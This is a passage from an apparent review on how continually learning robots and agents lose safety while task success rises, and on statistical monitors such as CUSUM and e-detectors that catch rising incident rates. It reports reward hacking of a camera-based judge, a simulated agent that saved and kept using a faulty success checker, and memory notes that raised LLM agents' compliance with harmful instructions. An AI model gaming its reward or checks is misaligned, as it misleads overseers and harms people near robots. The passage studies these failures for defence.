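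The ant failed even when the friction stayed constant. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This is *policy collapse*, a fall to near-total failure that further training doesn't reverse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to both kinds of damage, because the ant forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it. They note that such experiments typically stop at 3 million steps, about when this decline began.

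As training went on, the weights grew steadily and many of the network's units stopped responding. One cause was the default settings of the optimizer, the routine that sets the size of each weight change. These settings allowed occasional very large changes, and adjusting them made the failure less severe.

The remedies resemble those for drifting gains. *L2 regularization* pulls every weight towards zero, as leakage does in an adaptive controller, and has a similar drawback. When it was strong enough to prevent the decline, it also kept the ant from finding better ways to walk. The most effective remedy combined weaker L2 regularization with *continual backpropagation*, which occasionally resets a few of the least-used units to fresh random values. With both, the ant kept improving at constant friction throughout the 50 million steps.

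Later studies of VLAs have not found this decline, but they are short. Hu and colleagues trained VLAs on up to 30 tasks in sequence, and the models still learned well. In Zhu and colleagues' one-armed sequence, the VLA scored an average of 11.6 points higher on later tasks than when it learned those tasks alone, even as it forgot earlier ones. A network can therefore forget badly without losing plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss may not appear over a few tasks, and that even their largest networks lost some plasticity. No one has tested whether a VLA would keep learning through years of updates.

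### Retained skill and retained safety

The four VLA studies measure task performance. Zhu and colleagues come closest to scoring harm by deducting half a point when the robot knocks over a can or crushes the box it is packing. A robot that puts both cans in the box but crushes it still scores 87.5 out of 100. A robot could therefore start handling objects more roughly while its backward transfer stays near zero.

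Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, did count violations over a series of changes, in simulation. One of their robots was an ant with a speed limit. After every million steps, they removed two of its legs or restored them, and the robot kept learning. It incurred a cost whenever it exceeded the limit:

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
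|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |

Forgetting here is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of the reward gained in training. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting but not violations of the speed limit. Violations appeared to rise, but this could be chance, with only five runs per method. The ant robot earns reward for running fast, so a policy that retains this skill also keeps breaking the limit. Violations are rare once a policy forgets how to run.

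Constrained policy optimization, which limits the average cost during training, had far fewer violations but forgot the most. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, also found that this method forgot more than EWC. Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward, worked well for the ant. But an arm that had to avoid tipping a coffee mug succeeded at only 14% of its tasks with Safe EWC, compared with 89% with plain PPO.

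There is less evidence from outside these simulations. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes robot experiments by Josifovski and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing changes to important weights reduced forgetting while average safety costs stayed under control. A limit on average cost can still permit individual violations. *SLowRL* (2026) counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during fine-tuning of a deliberately fragile trotting policy. Over a single round of fine-tuning, training all the weights without safety mechanisms caused an average of 14.25 failures, while the paper's low-rank method caused none.

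None of these studies reports how contact force or clearance changes from one version of a robot to the next, although some of the tools for such a comparison exist. *CarryOn* (2026) used a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, to test a VLA trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and found violations in 52.6% of episodes. *CarryOn* applied the benchmark only to fixed versions, but engineers could run it on every update.

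## Safety lost while task performance improves

A team that tracks task success has a fair chance of noticing forgetting, because forgetting lowers the score. Other updates make a robot less safe while its score rises. This risk is greatest when the learning objective counts only completed tasks, as it did for the fleets in Wang et al. and Yu et al.

### How counting only successes can multiply harm

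The factor exp(Q/λ) in Wang and colleagues' learning rule favours movements that are likely to succeed, and it works the same way on whole attempts. Suppose a robot fails harmlessly in 50% of its attempts, succeeds safely in 40%, and succeeds in the other 10% by a shortcut that brushes against someone. A success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and λ is set so that each success gets four times the weight of each failure.

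| Outcome | Before learning | After, if every success scores 1 | After, if safe successes score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 40% | 64% | 57% |
| Success by unsafe shortcut | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Harmless failure | 50% | 20% | 24% |

In the middle case, success rises from 50% to 80% and unsafe shortcuts rise from 10% to 16%. Shortcuts remain 20% of successes because the rule turns harmless failures into safe and unsafe successes in the same proportion as before. In the last column, the safe route takes longer and receives less reward because the rule discounts late rewards, so shortcuts rise from 20% to 25% of successes.

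A success-only objective makes a robot less likely to cause harm that spoils the task, such as dropping a cup, but it can increase harm that is compatible with success. Such harm is common in simulation. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked household tasks against formal safety rules and found violations in 6% to 21% of successful attempts, depending on the policy. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that fifteen policies with average success above 90% on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. Both studies tested fixed policies, so they show how much harm a success-only objective could amplify but not whether it does.

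### Harmless experience, harmful instructions

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a memory of experience from 269 harmless tasks and had them plan chores in a simulated household. The agents then received 269 harmful instructions, one of which was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. For each instruction, the agent retrieved the three most relevant notes from its memory and added them to its prompt.

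The researchers tested two kinds of memory. One was a fixed set of workflows extracted in advance from the harmless tasks. The other grew as the agent worked, with lessons added from each task. The table gives the percentage of harmful instructions the agents carried out. Dashes mark models left out of the control experiment described below.

| Model | No memory | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Longer prompt, no memory |
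|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

With the fixed memory, compliance with harmful instructions rose in all seven models. GPT-4o carried out 21 more harmful instructions than before. Qwen3-235B carried out nine more, which could be chance. If memory had no effect and the models' results were independent, the probability of a rise in all seven would be 1 in 128. The results are not fully independent, since every model faced the same instructions. Compliance also rose in all seven models on two tests of web-browsing agents.

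Longer prompts can make language models less reliable, so the notes might have done harm just by adding length. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes and padded the standing instructions to the same average length. Compliance stayed close to its original level in all five models tested, and fell below it in two. The harm therefore came from the notes' content rather than their length. Agents running Qwen3-14B also complied more often when they retrieved seven or nine notes than when they retrieved one or three.

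The proposed cause is *execution bias*. The agent's notes come from completed chores, so they describe how to act but include no cases where it should have refrained. In the candle example, the agent had a note to identify and activate key components, such as lighting. It cited this note when it planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet.

Execution bias explains only part of the rise. Annotators examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly fixed the format of the agent's answer, which let it complete a task that formatting errors had blocked. The agent had previously been safe in those cases at least partly because it couldn't format its answer correctly.

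The researchers repeated the safety test every 20 steps as the memory grew. Compliance rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. Repeating the test early would therefore have caught most of the change. In a longer run on web tasks with Qwen3-32B, unsafe behaviour rose slowly, from about 52% to just over 55% in more than 800 steps.

Deployed robots will sometimes receive harmful instructions, so Zhao and colleagues also mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. When the memory stored only refusals of these tasks, compliance with harmful instructions stayed low, but the agents completed fewer harmless chores, a fault called *over-refusal*. Compliance rose further when the memory stored only completed harmful tasks, and storing both gave results in between.

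This is limited evidence about robots because the household is simulated, the agents produce lists of steps such as "find candle" and "pick candle", and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Zhao and colleagues also don't tabulate how much the agents improved at harmless chores, so their evidence is stronger for the loss of safety than for the gain in performance.

Training can build the same bias into a model's weights. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations of safe tasks only. They tested the models on pairs of safe and hazardous tasks that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In simulation, the models completed more of both kinds of task as training went on. π₀, one of the four, ended up completing 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones.

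Chen and colleagues also ran π₀ on a physical arm, with harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin in place of a baby. After fine-tuning, the robot completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of the matching hazardous ones, which shows that it hardly distinguished between the two. Because the paper reports no hardware results from before fine-tuning, these figures don't show how much fine-tuning added to the hazard.

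When Chen and colleagues added as many demonstrations of refusal as safe demonstrations, the arm's hazardous completions fell to 0.4% while its safe completions held at 47.4%. Demonstrating refusals worked better for them than storing refusals did for Zhao and colleagues, possibly because the refusals they added came from the same kinds of scene as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and hazardous tasks looked or sounded alike.

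### A finger part that the tools do not report

Adding a safety condition to the objective may not be enough if the robot can't sense the hazard. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) used a frozen language model to control a simulated six-axis arm through nine basic tools. The agent rearranges objects on a table and can call the model at most 14 times per task. A second model call reads the agent's failures and rewrites its rules and its facts about the robot. Every number in a fact must come from a tool result.

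The starting version passed 42 of 99 episodes on kinds of task that the procedure never used for learning. Five improvement runs produced versions that passed 18 to 42 more. The improved agents mainly learned to use fewer requests. They made at least as many tool calls, but they put a whole pick-and-place into one request instead of pausing to look between steps. One set of learned rules included an instruction to place objects near the table and another to "never move in small vertical steps".

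An episode counted as unsafe if the arm or gripper touched the table. This happened in seven unseen episodes, all with improved versions. Yang and Xu replayed each one and found that the rear of the right finger had always touched first. That part sits 12 mm below the gripper's tip when the gripper points straight down.

The tools report only the position of the tip. In six of the episodes, the agent had moved the tip to 12 mm above the table. That left a fraction of a millimetre between the finger and the table, and the finger touched the table when the gripper closed. In the seventh, the gripper tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 mm above it.

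The agent could not have worked out the right clearance from its tools. The ban on unsupported numbers kept guesses out of the agent's facts, but it also excluded a true fact that no tool reported. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that executes movements should reject any command that would bring the gripper too close to the table, and that the agent should not be able to change this limit.

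The rule for accepting new versions included safety, but it was too weak to exclude contacts this rare. Results varied between identical runs. The starting version passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three runs, but 20 of the 51 changed outcome from one run to another. Yang and Xu therefore ran 24 validation tasks three times each. They accepted a new version if it passed at least three more of the 72 episodes than the current version and did not have more unsafe episodes than the current version.

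A version with no real improvement would gain those three passes about 28% of the time. The safety condition was also easy to meet by chance, because a version that touched the table in one of every 300 episodes on average would complete 72 episodes without contact almost 80% of the time.

The system could also change the method that guided its rewriting, and it kept one such change. Before comparing the new method with the old on unseen tasks, Yang and Xu pre-registered a safety criterion requiring that versions made with the new method have no more unsafe episodes than versions made with the old one. The new method's versions passed 443 of 594 episodes, compared with 304 for the old method's, but they failed the criterion because they touched the table twice and the old method's versions never did.

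The new method had two contacts and the old method had none, which is weak evidence that the new method is less safe. If each contact were equally likely under either method, both would occur under the new method a quarter of the time, and both came from a single version. The old method also had fewer chances of contact, because two of its three runs kept the starting version, which ran out of requests more often and so grasped less. Peng and colleagues found a similar effect in policies that seemed 78% to 83% safe before fine-tuning but broke the rules in 30% to 54% of the attempts in which they engaged with the task.

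On the tasks that Yang and Xu used to choose the new method, however, the old method had five unsafe episodes and the new method had one. This comparison is biased towards the new method because a low count was one of the conditions for choosing it.

The difference in total contacts, seven for the improved versions and none for the starting version, could also be due to chance. The reported runs add up to roughly 2,000 unseen episodes for the improved versions, or about one contact per 300 episodes, but only about 300 episodes for the starting version. At the same contact rate, the starting version would have had no contacts more than a third of the time.

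The location of the contacts is stronger evidence than their number, because all seven involved one part that the agent could not observe. The simulated arm follows commands exactly, but a real arm makes small errors in its movements and might touch the table more often if it left so little clearance.

### When the reward is wrong

In Yang and Xu's experiment, the simulator judged success correctly. On a physical robot, a learned model may have to judge it from camera images, and the policy then learns from the model's mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a vision model called Robometer. Training took place in simulation. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials per row:

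| Source of reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True outcome in the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer's rewards, success increased, but wrong-drawer openings nearly tripled. The increase in success was clear in simulation but could be due to chance on the physical arm. The increase in wrong-drawer openings is too large to be due to chance.

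The arithmetic of the worked example explains the result. Most failed attempts make little progress, so Robometer gives them low scores. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher, so training makes it more common. Robometer's overall accuracy hid this weakness. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

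Luo and colleagues largely removed the problem by scoring each attempt on re-rendered images that showed every object not named in the instruction in its original place. Opening the wrong drawer is rarely a safety incident, but the same mechanism would favour any unsafe act that a camera-based judge wrongly scores as progress.

Reward errors are easier to notice when they also prevent success. In an example from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model kept rising during training although the agent never completed its task. An agent can also create the error itself. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that saved a faulty success checker and kept using it. About 91% of the 699 later attempts that the checker passed had actually failed. That run ended with a 4.6% success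 rate, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for similar runs without the checker.

### Faster motion and harder contact

A correct but incomplete reward can change how a robot moves. In *REFINE-DP* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a humanoid robot's task time by an average of 15%, and the robot was faster both in simulation and on hardware. If the robot saved all of that time by moving faster, its average speed would rise by 18% and its kinetic energy, which must be absorbed in a collision, by 38%. But the earlier policy also moved hesitantly, so some of the gain may come from fewer pauses, as in Wang and colleagues' fleet.

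*SmoothVLA* (2026) measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in simulation. A VLA trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for success moved with more jerk than one trained on demonstrations in all four sets of tasks, averaging 0.402 m/s³ compared with 0.374.

Faster movement tends to cause harder contact. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) notes that shorter execution times increase speeds, accelerations and brief contact loads. Faster movement also often causes tasks to fail. In *RoboPace* (2026), a policy rarely succeeded at contact-heavy tasks when its movements were sped up, but was reliable when they were slowed down. A reward based only on success discourages speed that makes the task fail, but it doesn't penalize hard contact when the task still succeeds.

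*Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes such a contact on a physical legged robot that had learned in simulation to sit down. When trained with rewards for the task alone, the robot fell forward onto its extended front legs, and the impact pushed the torque in its knees past the safety limit. After the researchers added a reward for imitating a reversed recording of the robot standing up, it sat down more gently.

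Learning can make a robot's contact gentler when the reward accounts for gentleness. In *SpikeATac* (2025), a robot hand at first quickly crushed a paper object. After reinforcement learning on the physical robot, with rewards from human annotators, it could handle the object for long periods without damaging it. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) included a penalty for excessive impact force in the reward. There appear to be no published measurements of contact force on a physical robot before and after training for speed, so we don't yet know how often robots that learn to work faster also learn to hit harder.

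### Wear that success can hide

Practice wears out a robot's hardware, and the damage can go unnoticed while the success rate stays steady. As *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) explains, heat or a drop in voltage can make a joint move less far, later or less steadily than commanded. The policy may keep sending commands that suited the joint before it degraded.

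A policy that compensates for weak joints keeps the robot working but makes their weakness harder to notice. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes policies that receive information about the health of each joint. When five joints of a simulated four-legged robot weakened, the robot lost its balance under an ordinary policy. The health-aware policy kept it walking by shifting effort from the weak joints to the others. Someone watching only the robot's progress would see little wrong, much as the X-15's pilots overlooked failed components while the gains compensated. The healthy joints could also wear out sooner under the extra load.

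A robot that learns to compensate for wear can endanger people as well as hardware. If its finger pads have worn smooth, for example, it might learn to squeeze harder, which would restore its success rate but also make it more dangerous to a trapped hand. Rolling back the update would restore the gentler grip, but the pads would still be worn, so the robot might start dropping things again.

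## Detecting a rise in incidents

Because a robot can become more dangerous while its success rate rises, engineers have to count incidents as well as successes. The simplest record is a list of episodes, each marked 1 if it contained an incident and 0 otherwise. Suppose a fleet has one incident per 1,000 episodes at release, and an update later raises the rate to three per 1,000. Wang and colleagues' 16 robots completed 1,604 episodes in eight hours. At the new rate, that many episodes would produce about five incidents. But the old rate would also produce five or more by chance in about one such run in 40. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many days without mistaking a chance cluster of incidents for a rise in the rate.

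### Why a daily test fails in the end

One obvious method is to run an ordinary significance test every evening and raise an alarm if the day's incidents would be unlikely at the old rate. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still raises an alarm on up to 5% of evenings. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent tests, each with false-alarm probability α:

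1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If a test for a rise in incidents is run every evening on that day's data alone, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. If each test uses all the data since release, the tests overlap and the chance grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of planned tests. With α = 5%, a year of daily tests would need a level of about 0.014% each, which makes real changes hard to detect. A robot with no retirement date also has no fixed number of tests to divide by. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses a test whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often someone checks the data. The paper also describes how to turn such a test into a change detector by starting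 a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does.

### CUSUM step by step

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does something similar with a single number. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. The monitor keeps a score, W, which starts at zero. After each episode it adds an increment, ℓ, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is at the new rate than at the old one. If the result is negative, the monitor resets the score to zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h:

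Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

With an old rate p₀ of 0.001 and a new rate p₁ of 0.003, the increments are

incident: ℓ = ln(p₁/p₀) = +1.0986

no incident: ℓ = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] = −0.0020

The first incident lifts the score from 0 to 1.10. If the next 299 episodes are free of incidents, the score falls to 0.50, and another incident then lifts it to 1.60. About 548 clean episodes cancel one incident. The reset at zero keeps a good record from hiding a later change. Without it, 10,000 clean episodes would take the score to −20, and if the robot then became dangerous, it would take more than 18 incidents to bring the score back to zero.

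Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that false alarms come at least eʰ episodes apart on average, so setting h to 11.5 guarantees an average gap of about 100,000 episodes. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits Lorden as the first to frame the problem as minimizing the worst-case expected delay for a given gap between false alarms. He showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as that gap grows. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard when the observations are independent and both rates are known, as *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) recounts.

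The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple approximation for the delay. After the change, the score rises by an average of D per episode, so it takes about h/D episodes to reach the threshold, where

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

For a rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000, D is 0.0013 and the delay is about 8,900 episodes. The fleet has about 27 incidents in that time, 18 more than it would have had at the old rate. The table gives other cases, each with h = 11.5, independent episodes, and increments set for the new rate in that row:

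| Event | Old rate per 1,000 | New rate per 1,000 | Episodes before alarm | Events before alarm | Extra events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 1 | 1.5 | 106,000 | 159 | 53 |
| Incident | 1 | 2 | 29,700 | 59 | 30 |
| Incident | 1 | 3 | 8,900 | 27 | 18 |
| Incident | 1 | 10 | 820 | 8 | 7 |
| Near miss | 50 | 100 | 560 | 56 | 28 |

A small rise in the incident rate can do more harm than a large one before it triggers an alarm. Halving the increase from 1 extra incident per 1,000 to 0.5 makes the delay nearly four times as long, so more extra incidents occur. Tracking near misses gives much faster warning because they are common. Detecting a doubling of the near-miss rate from 5% to 10% takes about 560 episodes, a sixteenth of the number needed to detect the tripled incident rate.

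Making false alarms rarer delays detection relatively little. Raising the guaranteed gap between false alarms from 100,000 episodes to a million adds 2.3 to the threshold and about 1,800 episodes to the 8,900-episode detection delay.

Lorden's bound is also very conservative for events this rare. With these increments and h = 11.5, false alarms are actually more than 100 million episodes apart on average. A threshold of about 4.2 would reduce that gap to 100,000 episodes and cut the detection delay to about 2,800 episodes, or eight incidents. But the lower threshold depends more on an accurate estimate of the old rate. If the true old rate were 1.5 per 1,000, false alarms would come about every 18,000 episodes, compared with more than 400,000 at h = 11.5.

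### What pooling a fleet gains and hides

When every robot runs the same policy, engineers can combine all their episodes into one score. Yu and colleagues' 96 robots completed about 24 episodes a minute, or 15 an hour each. If an update tripled the incident rate on all of them, the pooled score would take about six hours to reach the threshold, compared with about 590 hours for one robot monitored alone. For the near misses in the table, the delays would be 23 minutes for the pooled score and 37 hours for one robot. Even the pooled monitor may be too slow to identify the update responsible. If the fleet received a new version every 23 minutes, it would run about 16 versions in those six hours.

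Pooling incidents across the fleet works badly when only a few robots get worse. With increments set for a rise from 1 to 3 incidents per 1,000 episodes, the score rises on average only if the fleet's overall rate exceeds 1.82. If one robot in a fleet of 96 triples its rate, the overall rate reaches only 1.02. To push the overall rate past 1.82, that robot alone would need about 80 incidents per 1,000 episodes, or at least 40 robots would have to triple their rates.

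A separate score for each robot avoids this dilution. It need not add false alarms, because 96 scores that each give one false alarm per 100,000 of their own episodes together give one per 100,000 fleet episodes. Running the pooled score as well could double the false alarm rate, but raising every threshold by 0.7 would compensate. If one robot's incident rate jumped to 100 per 1,000 episodes, its own score would reach the threshold in about seven hours, after about 11 incidents. If the rate only tripled, this would take about 590 hours. The detection time of a score for each site would fall between those of the robot and pooled scores. If the rate tripled for all ten robots at one site, the site's score would reach the threshold in about 59 hours.

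A pooled rate can also rise when no robot has changed. Suppose one site has 0.5 incidents per 1,000 episodes and a more crowded site has 5.5. If the crowded site does a tenth of the fleet's work, the overall rate is 1 per 1,000. If its share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 3, which is the change the monitor was built to detect. The monitor can avoid this effect by using separate old and new rates for each site when it calculates the increments, and it can still add the increments into one score.

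### When nobody knows the new rate

To set the increments, engineers have to guess how far the incident rate will rise. If they set them for 3 incidents per 1,000 and the rate rises only to 1.5, the score still falls on average, and an alarm occurs only if incidents happen to cluster. *E-processes* can cover many possible new rates at once.

An e-process works like a gambler's stake in a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The stake starts at one unit and never falls below zero. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake is at most one unit whenever the gambler stops. Ville's inequality then implies at most a 5% chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units. An engineer can check the stake after every episode without weakening this guarantee, whereas repeating an ordinary test every day raises the chance of a false alarm.

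For incidents, each episode multiplies the stake by

L = exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ exp(λ))

where X is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The value of λ that suits a rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 makes an incident triple the stake and a clean episode multiply it by 0.998. The logarithms of these two factors are the CUSUM increments.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turn such bets into a change detector by adding a new unit of money before every episode. One version, which they base on an older method called Shiryaev–Roberts, tracks the total:

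Mₙ = Lₙ(Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

While nothing has changed, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected amount put in, one unit per episode. If the alarm sounds only when the total reaches 100,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 100,000 episodes. CUSUM corresponds to tracking the largest single stake instead of the total, so at the same threshold the Shiryaev–Roberts version never raises its alarm later than CUSUM does.

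Because the new rate is unknown, the gambler splits each unit among bets of different sizes. The bets that suit the actual rate grow fastest and soon make up most of the total. The guarantee still holds because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. It also doesn't require the episodes to be independent. The chance of an incident may vary between episodes, as long as it never exceeds p₀ given everything that has happened so far.

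Detection takes moderately longer when the new rate is unknown. For a rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000, Shin and colleagues' bounds limit the worst average delay to about 11,000 episodes for CUSUM set to the correct new rate, and to about 15,600 for a mixture that covers every new rate from 1.5 to 100 per 1,000. Both figures are upper limits for the same guaranteed gap between false alarms, so the actual difference may be smaller.

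Shin and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation in which the chance of an event rose from 50% to 60%. They aimed for 500 observations between false alarms and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. CUSUM set to the true new rate had the shortest worst average delay, 91.3 observations. A common alternative that re-estimates the new rate from the data at every step had the longest, 123.7. The two e-detectors, which were designed for any new rate between 51% and 99%, had worst average delays between these figures. The Shiryaev–Roberts version sometimes detected the change faster than CUSUM when the change came late, although it used the cautious general threshold and the other methods used thresholds tuned by simulation.

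### Falling reward within an episode

An incident record gives only one number per episode. Many robots trained by reinforcement learning also receive a reward at every time step, which could help detect trouble sooner. But rewards at neighbouring steps are correlated, and their average and variability change over the episode. In the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps. These rewards therefore violate standard CUSUM's assumption that observations are independent and follow the same distribution.

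Greenberg and Mannor treat a whole episode as one observation with many parts. From earlier episodes they estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each step's reward varies and how the steps vary together. They then replace the plain average with a weighted sum, using the weights

w = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones. If the rewards follow a normal distribution and fall by the same amount at every step, no other test at the same false-alarm rate detects the fall more often.

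Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both rewards by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fault is hard to see. If each reward is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the weights are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the shift is about five times as large relative to the noise. A test on the plain sum would need about 25 times as many episodes for the same power.

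To set a threshold suited to correlated data, the method also draws whole episodes at random from the earlier record, which preserves the correlations within each episode, and joins them into thousands of artificial histories. It then sets the threshold so that 5% of these histories contain a false alarm.

They tested the method in simulation on HalfCheetah, a walking humanoid and Pendulum, in which the agent has to keep a pole upright. After training, they stopped the agents from learning and changed their surroundings or bodies, for example by increasing gravity or altering the size of the humanoid's legs. In other experiments, they raised the penalty for using force. False alarms stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. The new tests detected every increase in the force penalty, usually within a few episodes, while CUSUM and a test of the average reward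 detected few of them. In Pendulum, the average-reward test missed the change even when the penalty had tripled.

The weights can also make the test fail. This happened when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, because rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at those with the largest weights. Running the weighted test alongside two standard tests gave reasonable results in every case they tried. The method also needs a record of normal behaviour. Greenberg and Mannor used 3,000 to 10,000 earlier episodes, though about 300 were enough for reasonable results in HalfCheetah.

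That record goes out of date if the robot keeps learning. A useful update may change both the average reward and its correlations, and the test would then compare the robot with an outdated version of itself. The test would also raise no alarm if the robot became more dangerous while its reward rose.

### Monitoring a system that keeps learning

Later research has extended sequential tests to classifiers and forecasting models that update after deployment. No published trial appears to have used these tests on a physical robot that keeps learning.

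*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for classifiers that adjust themselves to new data. The monitor compares the average error of all the versions used so far with the error of the original, frozen model. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error by more than a chosen tolerance. Because the comparison is always with the original model, successive updates cannot gradually lower the standard. In the paper's experiments, which covered several kinds of adaptation and changes in the data, the monitor reliably detected excessive error and raised no false alarms.

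A monitor that averages the incident rate since deployment is slow to detect a late change. If a fleet ran for 100,000 episodes at 1 incident per 1,000 and the rate then rose to 3 per 1,000, the average would take another 100,000 episodes to reach 2 per 1,000. CUSUM avoids this delay because its reset discards most of the old record.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different fault in monitors that use a learning system's own errors. The researchers' system corrected a frozen model's forecasts and used its latest errors both to learn and to check whether something had gone wrong. The monitor, a betting test, assumed that if nothing had changed, the errors would be equally likely to arrive in any order. It raised alarms in all 135 runs on data with no added faults.

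Overlapping data explained much of the problem. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one unusual outcome affected many scores in a row. In a simulation where nothing changed, false alarms occurred in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. A team monitoring robots would make the same mistake if it recalculated the incident rate over the last 100 episodes after every episode and treated each result as new evidence. CUSUM avoids this by counting each episode once.

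Han, Li and colleagues also found that learning could hide a lasting change. The adaptive system adapted to the change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal, while the frozen model's errors stayed high. Incident counts are harder to hide because they measure harm directly. But a monitor that tracks only the robot's training error could miss a change that comparison with a reference policy would reveal.

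### Rare events, wrong labels and slow change

A sequential test is unsuitable for detecting a rise in the most serious harm because it has to count several events before it can raise an alarm. If severe injuries rose from 1 to 3 per 100,000 episodes, the monitor would need about 27 injuries, spread over about 890,000 episodes. Even if the injuries happened in consecutive episodes, it could not raise an alarm before the eleventh. Engineers would have to stop and investigate after the first, whatever the monitor's score. A record with no severe injuries is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If all 9,834 episodes in Yu and colleagues' run had been free of them, that would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per 10,000.

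Near misses provide more data, but they help only if they rise and fall with the injuries they stand for. An update that made a robot keep further from people but move faster could reduce near misses while making the remaining collisions worse. Another option is to score each episode's harm between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues give an e-detector for such scores, which multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(X/m − 1)

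where X is the episode's harm and m is the highest acceptable average. With m = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, a clean episode multiplies the stake by 0.99, a near miss scored at 0.01 by 1.09, and an injury scored at 1 by about 11. One injury then counts for far more than one near miss, but somebody has to choose the scores.

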